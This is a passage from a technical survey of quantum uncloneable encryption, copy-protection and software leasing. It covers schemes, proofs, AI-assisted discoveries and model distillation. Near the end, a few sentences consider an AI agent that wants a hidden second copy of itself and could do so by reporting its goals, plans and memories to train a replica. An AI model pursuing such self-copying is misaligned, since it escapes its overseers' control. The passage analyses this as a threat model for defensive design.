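With a classical ciphertext, Bob and Charlie always win, because the pirate gives each of them a copy. With a quantum ciphertext, they can still win half the time by agreeing on a random bit beforehand and both answering with it. They also win half the time if the pirate gives the whole ciphertext to Bob, who decrypts it while Charlie guesses. Or the pirate could toss a coin to decide which of them gets it. Each is then right three-quarters of the time, but both are right only half the time, since whenever one is wrong the other is right. This last strategy caused a lot of trouble for people trying to prove schemes secure.

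No scheme can push the pirates' chance of success below one half, so cryptographers ask how far above one half it can rise. In *Towards Unconditional Uncloneable Encryption*, Botteron, Broadbent and colleagues (2024) call a scheme weakly secure if this excess tends to zero as the security parameter grows, and strongly secure if it is negligible.

Unlike in certified deletion, nobody reports back to Alice. She knows before sending the message that Bob and Charlie cannot both read it, but she never finds out whether either of them did. Bob may also keep the ciphertext for as long as he likes and decrypt it. Uncloneable encryption therefore limits the number of readers to at most one, whereas certified deletion can reduce it to zero and give Alice evidence of that.

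The limit also applies only to the ciphertext. After decrypting, Bob has ordinary bits, and only the rule against communicating stops him from sending them to Charlie. If the message were an agent's code, Bob could copy it as many times as he liked. Preventing this would require keeping the code in quantum form while it runs, which is the aim of copy-protection.

### From tamper detection to an open problem

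*Uncloneable Encryption* (Gottesman, 2003) used the name before the game was defined, for a scheme in which an eavesdropper cannot copy an encrypted message for later decoding without the receiver noticing. She can still steal the ciphertext, but then the receiver never gets it. Gottesman admitted that the name might overstate the scheme's security, because he had not ruled out that she could split the ciphertext into two states that each reveal a good deal about the message once she has the key.

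In *Uncloneable Quantum Encryption via Oracles*, Broadbent and Lord (2019) took up that question, defined the game, and relabelled Gottesman's property "tamper-evident". Their first scheme masks an n-bit message with a random string and stores each masked bit in a BB84 state. The pirate's best attack is to measure every qubit in the halfway basis, as a cheating Bob could in certified deletion, and give both accomplices the results. Both then recover the whole message with probability about 0.85ⁿ. For 100 bits that is one in 7.5 million, which is small but far higher than the one in 10³⁰ chance of a blind guess.

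This bound covers only attempts to guess the entire message. Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states*, point out that Bob and Charlie might both learn only the first bit, which may be the answer to a sensitive yes-or-no question. Under the stronger requirement, the adversaries choose two messages, Alice encrypts one of them at random, and Bob and Charlie must not both be able to identify it with probability much above one half. For one-bit messages, this is the game above.

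Broadbent and Lord's second scheme improves the bound to about 9/2ⁿ by passing the encoded string through a function that the proof treats as perfectly random (the random oracle model). For a one-bit message the bound is 4.5, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1, and it first drops below 1 at four bits. Broadbent and Lord could prove the stronger requirement only against accomplices who share no entanglement. Ananth, Kaleoglu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Unclonable Encryption, and More*, achieved it against all accomplices, but again with a random oracle. They also showed that strong security is impossible if the key and the message completely determine the ciphertext, so Alice has to add randomness that isn't determined by the key.

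One natural way to add it fails. Alice could encode random bits in BB84 states and use their parity as the message, but Coladangelo and colleagues had found earlier that the pirates still win 85 per cent of the time however many qubits she uses. Guessing each bit separately does little better than chance on a long parity, but a joint measurement on all the qubits gives a classical record from which anyone who later learns the bases can work out the parity with that accuracy.

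### One bit, first weakly and then at great cost

*Uncloneable Encryption from Decoupling* (Bhattacharyya and Culf, 2025; published in *Nature Physics* in 2026) gave the first proof without a random oracle or any other assumption. Alice picks a completely random basis for the joint state of all her qubits. BB84 bases are very special cases of such bases. She encodes 0 as a random state from the first half of the basis and 1 as a random state from the second half.

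Their argument rests on the monogamy of entanglement, which means that the more strongly Alice's system is entangled with Bob's, the less it can be entangled with Charlie's. They prove that for a random enough measurement, at least one of Bob and Charlie gets a result almost independent of Alice's. The pirates' edge then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log q)/q for q qubits. This security is weak because Alice has to more than double the number of qubits to halve the edge. The scheme can still run efficiently, because certain smaller families of bases approximate a fully random basis well enough.

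In March 2026, Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf proved in *The uncloneable bit exists* that the edge for fully random bases is much smaller, at most about 2^(−q/8), so eight more qubits halve the bound. They had to treat Bob and Charlie together throughout. The hardest states to analyze were mixtures in which Alice is maximally entangled sometimes with Bob and sometimes with Charlie, which the coin-tossing pirate produces. However, their proof does not work for the smaller families of bases, and encrypting with fully random ones takes time exponential in the number of qubits, which makes it impractical at any useful size.

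### The Pauli scheme

On 23 July 2026, two papers gave an efficient scheme that leaves attackers only an exponentially small edge over guessing. One was by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, and the other was Ragavan's *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (2026). The three researchers have since merged their work in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026).

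The scheme uses the Pauli operators, which can be treated here as four instructions for a single qubit. Z means measure in the computational basis, X means measure in the diagonal basis, and Y means measure in a third basis, made of the states (|0⟩ + i|1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − i|1⟩)/√2. Each measurement gives a sign, + for the first state of the basis and − for the second. I means leave the qubit alone, and its sign is always +. A Pauli operator on n qubits is a list of n of these letters, and its value is the product of their signs. The possible values, +1 and −1, are its eigenvalues, and a state that gives one of them with certainty is an eigenstate.

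Alice's key is a random list of n letters, excluding the all-I list. To encrypt 0 she prepares a random eigenstate with value +1, and to encrypt 1 a random eigenstate with value −1. Suppose n = 4, the key is X I Z Y, and the bit is 1. She needs an odd number of minus signs on qubits 1, 3 and 4, so she picks one of the four possibilities at random, say −, +, +. She then prepares the four qubits as |−⟩, a random bit, |0⟩ and (|0⟩ + i|1⟩)/√2. Someone with the key measures qubits 1, 3 and 4 in the right bases and multiplies the signs to get −1, which means the bit is 1. Encryption and decryption never require acting on two qubits at once, so the scheme needs little more equipment than BB84.

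For every n and every attack, the probability that Bob and Charlie are both right is at most

½ + ½ √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1)).

| Qubits n | 2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1) | Upper bound on the pirates' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/15 | 0.758 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 0.5005 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.5 + 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Two qubits are too few. With a hundred, the pirates win less than one more game in two quadrillion than they would by tossing a coin. Every two additional qubits halve this advantage. Broadbent, Culf and Denis Rochette had already shown that no scheme with n qubits and error-free decryption can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

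The scheme differs from the failed parity scheme only in allowing I and Y as well as X and Z. The proof works for any set of K keys and limits the attackers' edge over random guessing to at most ½√(2ⁿ/K). X and Z alone give 2ⁿ keys, so the limit is ½, which doesn't rule out a success probability of 1. Allowing all four letters raises the number of keys to nearly 4ⁿ and lowers the limit to about ½√(1/2ⁿ).

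Real qubits make errors, and a single wrong sign flips the decrypted bit. A 100-letter key has about 75 letters other than I, so if each measurement goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, the receiver gets the wrong bit 39 per cent of the time. Alice can encode her qubits in a publicly known error-correcting code, although this requires many more qubits. The code doesn't weaken the scheme, because the pirate could apply or undo the encoding himself.

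### Why the bound holds

As in the proof for certified deletion, Alice can send halves of entangled pairs and delay her own measurements. Here she waits until the pirate has split what he received. Her result is a random sign, which serves as her bit.

Let p_B and p_C be the probabilities that Bob and Charlie are right, and p_≠ the probability that they name different bits. If they differ, exactly one of them is right. So p_B + p_C counts every win twice and every disagreement once, and

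p_win = (p_B + p_C − p_≠) / 2.

Substituting b = 2p_B − 1, c = 2p_C − 1 and d = 2p_≠ gives a simpler form, p_win = ½ + ¼(b + c − d). In the full proof, b, c and d are matrices, each an average over all the keys, but treating them as numbers is enough to show how the argument works.

The proof uses the Pauli operators only once, to show that the product bc is at most γ = 2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1). The product has one term for every pair of keys. Any two Pauli operators either commute, so their order makes no difference, or anticommute, so swapping them changes the sign. Each operator in the key set commutes with half of all the Pauli operators and anticommutes with the other half. Swapping the order in every term gives plus and minus signs spread so evenly that the terms almost cancel.

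The coin-tossing pirate gives b = c = ½, so their product is ¼ for any number of qubits. This is an obstacle to the proof. If b and c were independent numbers, they could not both be large and the proof would be finished. *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026) calls the obstacle the "curse of 3/4". An argument based only on how often each accomplice is right can never bring the bound below three-quarters.

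The way round it is to give less weight to cases where the two disagree, since they lose those anyway. Set t = (b + c − d)/2, so that p_win = ½ + t/2, and suppose t is positive. The weight is

f = 2t / (2t + d),

which is 1 if they always agree and falls as they disagree more. The bound on the product survives, so that bcf ≤ γ. (One expands f as a power series in the operators that describe agreement. Bob's and Charlie's operators act on different systems, so they can move to the outside of each term, where they cannot make it bigger.) Then

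(b + c)² f = (b − c)² f + 4bcf.

Because b + c = 2t + d, the left side equals 4t² + 2td. Whenever only one accomplice is right, the two disagree, so b and c differ by at most d. The first term on the right is therefore at most d²f, which is at most 2td, and the second is at most 4γ. The 2td cancels, which leaves t² ≤ γ, so p_win ≤ ½ + ½√γ. With matrices, the order of multiplication matters, and Ananth and colleagues carry out the same steps on the state for which t is largest.

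### What the AI contributed

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the construction and the proof, as stated in both July papers. The merged paper's table on AI use has "yes" for the approach, the proof, the writing and the search for errors, and "no" only for asking the research question.

The question had come from a talk that month at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which Sahai and Ragavan had both heard. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, published on 31 July 2026, Ragavan ran the system in two-hour stretches and redirected it between them. He writes that in the first rounds its agents proved bounds that stayed above one half by a constant, mostly with a heavy general-purpose optimisation method. He pressed them to look for a proof based on simple estimates of the size of matrices, and they found one in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai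 instead used a program built at the University of California, Los Angeles, that has models propose solutions and criticise them. They submitted their paper three hours and eighteen minutes before Ragavan submitted his. According to *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, an account from Ananth's university, UCSB, a doctoral student heard about both proofs on the same afternoon and put the authors in touch.

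Botteron, Broadbent and colleagues had already proposed part of the construction. They encoded a bit in the sign of a Pauli operator, but required all the keys to anticommute with one another, which limits n qubits to 2n + 1 keys. They conjectured an edge of 1/(2√K) for K keys and proved it for up to seven. With the most keys that 100 qubits allow, that edge is still 3.5 per cent. The 2026 work extended the scheme from this small set of keys to nearly all Pauli operators and supplied a proof. Ananth told Scientific American that just before posting he remembered seeing the scheme somewhere. Broadbent called the construction an obvious thing to look into in hindsight, and worried that AI can now do the kind of work she would give to graduate students.

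Two runs of one model on one question are weak evidence that an answer is right. Ragavan's proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, is better evidence. He made it with another OpenAI system, Codex GPT-5.6 Sol. The proof fully covers the correctness of decryption and the security bound, so a sceptical reader has to check only that the definitions describe the intended game. It does not cover the scheme's efficiency, but that is easy to see from the description, since Alice and the receiver each handle n qubits one at a time. It also leaves out the extension to reusable keys and long messages, because that depends on other people's results.

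### Longer messages and simpler states

Alice cannot protect a long message by encrypting each bit separately. Suppose the message is either 00 or 11. The pirate gives the first bit's ciphertext to Bob and the second's to Charlie. Once they learn the keys, each can decrypt one bit and infer the other.

Within days of the July papers, Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf (2026), in *Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages*, solved this without new assumptions and, as they note, without AI tools. Alice writes an m-bit message into the first m of n qubits, fills the rest with random bits, and scrambles everything with a random Clifford operation, one that turns every Pauli operator into another. The key says which operation she used. Bob and Charlie can both tell which of two messages she sent with probability at most

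½ + ½ · 2^(−(n−m+1)/2).

Security depends only on the number of extra qubits, so a million-bit message needs 99 of them to be as safe as a single bit encoded in 100 qubits. However, the scrambling must act on many qubits jointly, and it requires a long key. A random Clifford operation on n qubits takes about 2n² bits to describe, so the key for the million-bit message would be about two trillion bits long.

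In August 2026 Coladangelo and colleagues returned to a scheme that needs only the simplest hardware. Alice encodes a random string in BB84 states and hides her bit behind the parity of a random subset of the string. The failed scheme had used the parity of the whole string. The subset is part of the key, so the pirate does not know which parity matters. They prove that if Bob and Charlie can both guess the bit with probability ½ + Δ/2, they could also both recover the entire string with probability at least Δ⁴. Broadbent and Lord showed that this second probability is at most about 0.85ⁿ, so Δ must approach zero as the string grows. The fourth power makes the guarantee loose. The scheme needs nearly 900 qubits to match the security proved for the Pauli scheme with 100, though numerical evidence suggests that the true Δ is far smaller than the bound. GPT-5.6 Ultra found this proof too, after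 its users gave it the two July papers, and they report spending considerable time working out why it is true. Ananth independently proved a similar theorem with a weaker bound in *Non-Local Search-to-Decision Reduction over F2, and More* (2026).

In all these schemes, each key can protect only one message. Ananth and Kaleoglu built reusable and public-key versions from standard computational assumptions in *Unclonable Encryption, Revisited* (2021), but only for the weaker requirement that the two readers cannot both recover the whole message. Ragavan's result, combined with a general method by James Bartusek and Eli Goldin, gives encryption with reusable keys that meets the stronger requirement for messages of any length. It also needs a computational assumption, which is unavoidable because reusable uncloneable encryption cannot be secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

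## Copy-protected programs and the functions that cannot be protected

Copy-protection is meant to keep protecting a program while it runs, whereas uncloneable encryption stops protecting a message once somebody has decrypted it. The vendor encodes the program in a quantum state that its holder can run on any input, as often as they like, but cannot turn into two working programs. This is the closest thing in quantum cryptography to an agent that nobody can copy. However, it cannot work for every program, and nobody knows whether it could work for an AI model.

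### Aaronson's definition and the piracy game

Aaronson (2011) defined copy-protection in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, first presented in 2009. A vendor uses the description of a function f to prepare a quantum state. A customer uses the state to compute f(x) for any input x. A pirate buys k of these states and tries to turn them into k + r programs for a group of freeloaders. Each freeloader then has to compute f(x) on an input the pirate could not foresee.

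Aaronson counts how many freeloaders answer correctly on average. If f gives yes-or-no answers, the pirate can always reach an average of k + r/2 by passing on the k genuine programs and leaving the other r freeloaders to guess. A good scheme prevents the pirate from doing much better.

Most recent work uses a simpler game with one program and two recipients, much like the one for uncloneable encryption:

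1. The vendor picks a function at random from a known family and gives the pirate its quantum program.
2. The pirate splits the program between Bob and Charlie, who cannot communicate afterwards.
3. The vendor sends each of them a fresh random input.
4. They win if both return the right output.

The chance of winning must be negligible if the outputs are long strings, and at most negligibly above one half if they are single bits, as with an uncloneable bit.

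*New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, by Aaronson, Liu and colleagues, gives an example that shows why the two halves have to pass together. A pirate could prepare a superposition in which either Bob has the working program and Charlie has a dud, or the reverse. Another pirate might prepare a superposition in which either both have working programs or both have duds. Tested separately, each half works about half the time for either pirate, but only the second pirate has copied anything.

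Testing the halves repeatedly doesn't settle the matter either, because each test can change a quantum program. Aaronson and colleagues therefore use a measurement that finds the fraction of inputs on which a program succeeds and leaves it with that success rate. In their definition, the pirate wins if both halves score above a threshold, and the vendor decides what counts as a correct output. If the program signs documents, two halves that produce different but valid signatures should count as two copies, even though neither computes exactly the original function.

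As with public quantum money, a pirate with unlimited computing power could search for a state that works. Copy-protection therefore always depends on computational assumptions, unlike the uncloneable bit.

### Running the program without using it up

A customer can run a quantum program more than once, even though reading a quantum state usually disturbs it, because a measurement disturbs the state only to the extent that the result is uncertain. Aaronson uses a lemma that if a measurement gives a particular result with probability 1 − ε, one can afterwards restore the state to within a distance of √ε from the original. This distance limits how well any later test could detect the change.

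The customer runs the program, measures only the output, and then reverses the computation to recover the original state almost exactly. If the program gives the right output except with probability 10⁻²⁰, each run shifts the state by at most 10⁻¹⁰, and a million runs shift it by at most one part in 10,000.

This works only if each input has one nearly certain output. A language model that picks its words at random does not meet this condition unless its vendor makes the random numbers part of the input, so that the same prompt and numbers always give the same text.

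A vendor could achieve a low error rate by selling many imperfect copies of a program together and letting the customer take a majority vote of their outputs. But Aaronson notes that the customer could then give half the copies to a friend, and both would have programs that work slightly less reliably. The schemes described next avoid this problem because each program makes almost no errors on its own.

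### Coset states

In *Hidden Cosets and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2021), Coladangelo, Liu and colleagues built copy-protected decryption keys and pseudorandom functions from coset states. Measuring the qubits of a coset state in the computational basis gives a random bit string from one hidden set, and measuring them in the diagonal basis gives a random bit string from a second hidden set.

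To make one on n qubits, the vendor picks a subspace A, a set of n-bit strings that contains the bitwise sum of any two of its members. A contains 2^(n/2) strings. Its partner A⊥ consists of all strings that share an even number of 1s with every string in A. The vendor also picks two random strings s and s′, which shift the two sets. The coset state is

2^(−n/4) Σ (−1)^(x·s′) |x + s⟩,

where the sum runs over all x in A, and x·s′ is the number of 1s that x and s′ share. An example with four qubits:

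| Set | Strings |
|---|---|
| A | 0000, 1010, 0111, 1101 |
| A + s, with s = 1000 | 1000, 0010, 1111, 0101 |
| A⊥ | 0000, 0101, 1110, 1011 |
| A⊥ + s′, with s′ = 0001 | 0001, 0100, 1111, 1010 |

The state is ½(|1000⟩ + |0010⟩ − |1111⟩ − |0101⟩). Measuring it in the computational basis gives one of the four strings in A + s, and measuring it in the diagonal basis gives one of the four in A⊥ + s′. The holder can make either measurement, but each destroys the information that the other would have revealed. Four qubits are too few for security, since a random guess lands in A + s a quarter of the time. With 256 qubits, that probability falls to 2⁻¹²⁸.

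BB84 states would be simpler, but anyone who can check them repeatedly can learn every qubit, and the holder of a program can always check by running it to see whether it still works. Wiesner's money fails for much the same reason when the bank returns valid notes. This attack does not work on coset states because their qubits are highly entangled. Coladangelo and colleagues proved that no efficient attacker can produce a string from each of the two sets, even with obfuscated programs that recognise the strings in both.

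### A key that only one person can use

In a simplified version of the decryption scheme, the secret key is a single coset state. The public key consists of two obfuscated programs, one that recognises strings in A + s and one that recognises strings in A⊥ + s′.

To encrypt a message, the sender tosses a coin and writes a small program. If the coin lands heads, the program outputs the message when given any string in A + s and outputs nothing otherwise. If it lands tails, the program requires a string in A⊥ + s′ instead. The ciphertext is entirely classical and consists of the toss result and an obfuscated version of the program.

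To decrypt after heads, the holder feeds the coset state into the program as a superposition. In the four-qubit example, the program runs on 1000, 0010, 1111 and 0101 at once. All four strings are valid, so every branch outputs the same message. Measuring the message therefore reveals nothing about which string produced it, and the holder can reverse the computation to restore the key to its original state. After tails, the holder follows the same steps but rotates every qubit into the other basis before running the program and rotates it back at the end.

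A pirate might measure the key and get 0010. This is an ordinary string, so the pirate can give it to any number of people, but it opens only the ciphertexts whose coin came up heads. The full scheme therefore uses many coset states and tosses a coin for each, and opening the ciphertext requires a correct string for every state. With 100 states, a given list of measured strings opens a new ciphertext with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

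Now suppose that Bob and Charlie can both decrypt. They receive separate ciphertexts, whose coins almost certainly differ for at least one coset state. For that state, Bob needs a string from A + s, say, and Charlie needs one from A⊥ + s′. The proof shows that if Bob could not produce his string, he could not distinguish his obfuscated program from one that never outputs anything. Since both can decrypt, Bob can produce a string from A + s while Charlie produces one from A⊥ + s′.

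Coladangelo and colleagues conjectured that no two separated people can do this, even if they learn A after the pirate has split the state, and Eric Culf and Thomas Vidick later proved it. If the pirate learned A before the split, the scheme would fail, because anyone who knows A can efficiently work out the two shifts and make more copies. The argument also needs two people, because one person with the intact key can always produce a string from whichever set they choose without contradicting the result.

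### From keys to programs

A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. To protect one, the vendor puts the key K into an obfuscated classical program and supplies the program along with a set of coset states. The program takes an input x and one string for each coset state. Each state corresponds to a bit of x, and its string must come from A + s if that bit is 0 or from A⊥ + s′ if it is 1. If all the strings are correct, the program outputs F(K, x). The input bits replace the coin tosses, and the holder again measures only the output.

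The obfuscated program must not reveal K. Indistinguishability obfuscation does not ensure this in general, since it guarantees only that programs with the same behaviour look alike once obfuscated. The proof therefore uses *puncturable* functions, for which the vendor can make a punctured key that works on every input except a chosen one. The true output at that input looks random even to someone who holds the punctured key. The proof replaces K with a key punctured at Bob's and Charlie's test inputs and writes the two missing outputs into the program. The program's behaviour stays the same, so nobody can notice the change. The proof then replaces those two outputs with random strings, which Bob and Charlie can obtain only by supplying the right coset strings.

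In this design, only the coset states are quantum. The code that computes the function is an ordinary file, which the pirate can copy freely but cannot run without the states.

### Which functions have protection

In 2009 Aaronson showed that copy-protection is possible for every unlearnable function. A function is unlearnable if nobody can reconstruct it efficiently by querying it. But the proof assumed a quantum oracle, a device that anyone can use without being able to look inside, and it only ruled out pirates who more than double the number of programs.

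Aaronson and colleagues improved on this in 2021 with an oracle that computes an ordinary classical function. Their program consists of a quantum token, such as a hidden-subspace state, and two black boxes. The token can sign a 0 or a 1, but nobody can obtain both signatures from one token. The first box takes x and a signature on 0 and returns H(x), where H is a random function. The second takes x and a signature on 1 and returns f(x) ⊕ H(x). The customer queries both boxes without measuring a signature and XORs the answers to get f(x).

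If Bob's half worked without the second box, Bob would see only random values of H and could compute f without further information about it, which would mean the pirate had learned f. The same holds for Charlie and the first box. Since f is unlearnable, both need both boxes. The proof then extracts a signature on 1 from Bob's half and a signature on 0 from Charlie's, which the token does not allow together. A vendor could replace the two boxes with obfuscated programs, but the proof would no longer apply.

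Other researchers have looked for schemes that need no oracle, which limits them to narrower families of functions. A point function outputs 1 on one secret input, such as a password, and 0 on all others. A compute-and-compare program generalises this by outputting 1 if some computation on the input gives a secret value. In *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model*, Coladangelo, Majenz and Poremba protected such programs to a limited degree by treating a hash function as perfectly random.

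*Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, 2026) removed the random oracle. Assuming indistinguishability obfuscation and the hardness of LWE, its schemes protect point functions, compute-and-compare programs and all puncturable functions. They also allow Bob and Charlie to receive the same input, whereas most earlier schemes gave them independent inputs. Independent inputs are the wrong test for a television company, whose subscribers all decrypt the same broadcast, and make even less sense for a password checker, where the only interesting input is the password. Behera and colleagues proved that a scheme can be secure against independent inputs and still fail when the inputs are identical.

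Behera and colleagues' proof, which they found with help from ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, draws on the 2026 work on uncloneable encryption. After the pirate has split a coset state, Bob and Charlie both receive a random u from A and a random v from A⊥, and both must name the bit u·s′ ⊕ v·s. This bit is the sign of a Pauli operator, so Behera and colleagues could adapt Ananth and Sahai's argument to show that the two can hardly do better than a coin toss. For 100 qubits their advantage is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Behera and colleagues also proposed a definition for decryption keys that implies all seven earlier ones, which they describe as progress towards a standard definition. Ananth and colleagues point out that another way to protect puncturable functions is to combine their uncloneable bit with an obfuscator for programs that are themselves quantum states.

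A vendor with many customers also has to worry that they will pool their copies. Ananth and Goldin (2025), in *Less is More*, showed how to give every customer an identical state, starting from any scheme that is secure when each customer's state is prepared independently. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More is Less*, studied a scheme with a quantum oracle, for functions whose outputs one can check without the function itself. Apart from small error terms, the pirate's chance of success after T queries is at most

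μ(T) + O(T²/2ⁿ),

where μ(T) is the best chance of learning the function from T queries, and the other term is the chance of cloning its n-qubit program. For a 100-qubit program, cloning takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ queries, or about 10¹⁵, and a modest stock of genuine copies doesn't reduce that. If μ(T) is large, though, the pirate has no need to clone anything.

### Functions that a user can learn

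A function that somebody can learn from its outputs cannot be copy-protected. Suppose a program has a secret 100-bit string a and, given an input x, outputs the parity of the number of positions where a and x both have a 1. A pirate runs it on the 100 inputs that contain a single 1. Each output reveals one bit of a, so after 100 runs the pirate can write an ordinary program for the function and copy it without limit.

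The quantum encoding makes no difference to the attack, because the pirate uses the program exactly as an honest customer would. The attack needs only correct answers, which any protected program has to give.

Aaronson's general version covers approximate learning, in which an efficient algorithm can query f and then produce a program that is right on a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. The pirate answers the algorithm's queries by running the protected program, which barely disturbs it, and can then produce as many programs as desired with practically the same success rate. These programs may be quantum states, so the pirate does not necessarily get readable code.

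The family of possible functions must therefore be enormous. If everyone knows that the vendor's program computes one of a million particular functions, a pirate can identify which one by running it on fewer than a million well-chosen inputs.

Learnable functions are a problem for copy-protection but not for obfuscation. A program that one can reconstruct from its outputs is trivial to obfuscate, since its code reveals nothing that the outputs don't. Copy-protection has to stop anyone from making a second working program, and hiding the first one's code does not achieve that.

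### Unlearnable functions that nobody can protect

Aaronson's oracle result left open whether learnability is the only obstacle to copy-protection. *Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2020) showed that it is not, by constructing functions that nobody can learn from queries but that no scheme can copy-protect. The construction assumes that LWE is hard and that quantum fully homomorphic encryption exists.

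Their trick exploits the difference between asking a program questions and having the program. The function contains two long random strings, a and b, and the keys of a homomorphic encryption scheme, under which anyone can run programs on encrypted data. In outline, it behaves as follows:

- On the all-zero input, it outputs an encryption of a, together with a "lockbox". The lockbox is an obfuscated program that decrypts any ciphertext it receives and, if the result is b, outputs the secret key.
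- On input a, it outputs b.
- On every other input, it outputs zero.

Someone who can only query the function can easily obtain the encryption of a and the lockbox. But they cannot read a, so they cannot use it to obtain b, and the lockbox opens only with an encryption of b. They can do no better than guess a long random string.

An attacker who has a working program can run it homomorphically on the encryption of a. The program outputs b on input a, so this gives an encryption of b, though the attacker still knows neither string. They put the encryption of b into the lockbox, receive the secret key, and decrypt both strings. They now know the whole function and can write it down as a classical program.

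The attack works on any encoding that computes the function correctly, including a quantum state, because quantum homomorphic encryption can run quantum programs. It also defeats schemes that only require a user to return the program, which are weaker than copy-protection. It doesn't contradict the oracle results, because an oracle has no code to run under encryption.

The function is highly artificial, and its designers built it so that anyone with a working copy can recover the original program. Aaronson and colleagues suggest that more natural programs may be safe, and they conjecture that every function that can be *watermarked* can be copy-protected. Watermarking a program means embedding a mark that nobody can remove without spoiling what the program does. The artificial function cannot be watermarked, because anyone who holds a marked copy can recover the original.

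### Whether anyone can learn an AI model

No theorem establishes whether a neural network's behaviour is unlearnable. Learnability is a property of a family of functions, and neural networks are too broad a family to be classified as a whole. A large enough network can compute a pseudorandom function, which nobody can learn if the usual assumptions hold, but also a simple parity, which anyone can learn, or Ananth and La Placa's artificial function. For a network trained on human text, the best evidence comes from *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

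In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated with its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. In the same month Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained a similar Alibaba model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The Alibaba model solved 8 of the 30 competition problems before this training and 15 after it, or 17 when they made it generate longer reasoning, compared with 18 for the Google model.

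Developers also distil rivals' models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The 16 million figure indicates how many queries a determined copier can make, but not how much the resulting models gained.

These results make it doubtful that a model's skills are unlearnable, but they don't show that anyone can learn its whole behaviour. The students had already learned mathematics and language from their own training, so the teacher's outputs supplied only part of what they could do. Their developers also measured test scores, and a student can match its teacher's score while giving different answers, or the same answers in different words. A distilled model would almost always lose a piracy game that requires the teacher's exact text, but it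 might well win one that counts any correct solution, as Aaronson and colleagues' definition allows. Both measured results date from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what it would cost to distil the strongest models of late 2026.

A company that offers a model over the internet can limit queries and close suspicious accounts. A vendor who hands over a copy-protected model gives up that control, because the holder can run it as often as they like. The problem is worse if the holder is the agent itself and wants a second copy. Unlike a password checker, which never reveals its password however long one keeps querying it, an agent can write down its goals, plans and memories when asked, then use the answers to train another model. It could not report its own weights this way, and the new model might differ from it in many respects, but even a rough copy with the same goals may be bad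 enough for someone worried about a hidden copy.

The positive theorems do not cover trained language models either. Those that need no oracle apply mainly to puncturable functions, whose output on one input looks random even to someone who can compute the function on every other input. Developers train language models to generalise, so the answer to one prompt usually resembles the answer to a paraphrase of it. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could puncture such a model in the required sense. The watermarking conjecture offers little more help, because a marked model is not watermarkable if a rival can distil it into an unmarked one that works about as well.

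## Leased programs and keys that can be returned

Leasing is a less ambitious goal than copy-protection. A lessor gives a program to a lessee, who runs it for, say, a month and then proves that they can no longer run it. The lessee may be able to copy the program during that month, but if they keep a working copy, they must fail the check at the end.

### What it means to lose a program

Ananth and La Placa defined secure software leasing through four procedures. The first generates the lessor's secret key, and the second turns a program C into a quantum state. The third, Run, uses the state to compute C(x) for an input x. The fourth, Check, uses the secret key to test whether a returned state is genuine. A dishonest lessee splits the state into a piece to return and a piece to keep. The scheme is secure if, whenever the returned piece passes Check, Run cannot compute C from the piece kept.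 They had trial versions and video game subscriptions in mind. They also defined a lease with no end date, under which the lessee cannot make two states that both work with Run.

Both definitions cover only copies that work with Run. Ananth and La Placa justify this with the example of Microsoft Office, where a pirated copy that does not run on Windows costs Microsoft little. But the restriction allows some very weak schemes. *Secure Software Leasing from Standard Assumptions* (2020) combines a watermarked program with a quantum token that nobody can duplicate. Run reads the watermark and runs the program only if the matching token is present. The lessee ends the lease by giving up the token. The watermarked program is an ordinary file, so the lessee can keep it and run it with software that skips the check, which the definition does not count as an attack.

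An agent with a hidden copy of itself would have no reason to use the official Run, so a useful definition has to cover every way of evaluating the program. But it cannot require that the lessee be unable to produce any output C(x), because the lessee may have written some down during the lease. Stricter definitions test the lessee on something they could not have prepared for, such as a ciphertext the lessor creates after the return.

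### Software with certified deletion

*Software with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) constructs leases that meet a stricter definition of this kind. A natural construction fails with BB84 states. It encrypts the program with certified deletion and supplies an obfuscated classical program that decrypts it internally, runs it on an input x and reveals only the output. The lessee can flip a qubit to change one bit of the hidden code, then learn about the code from how the output changes.

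If the obfuscated program rejected altered ciphertexts, the lessee could use the usual repeated-checking attack on the BB84 states. Flipping a qubit would cause a rejection only if the lessor had prepared it in the computational basis, so the lessee could learn every basis, then both read the program and produce a valid deletion certificate.

Bartusek and colleagues therefore hide each bit of the program with a separate coset state. In the earlier four-qubit example, the state is a superposition of the strings in A + s, which are 1000, 0010, 1111 and 0101. The lessor picks one string in each shifted set as its representative and uses that string's parity as a mask. If the representative here is 1000, the mask is 1, and the lessor stores a program bit of 1 as 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

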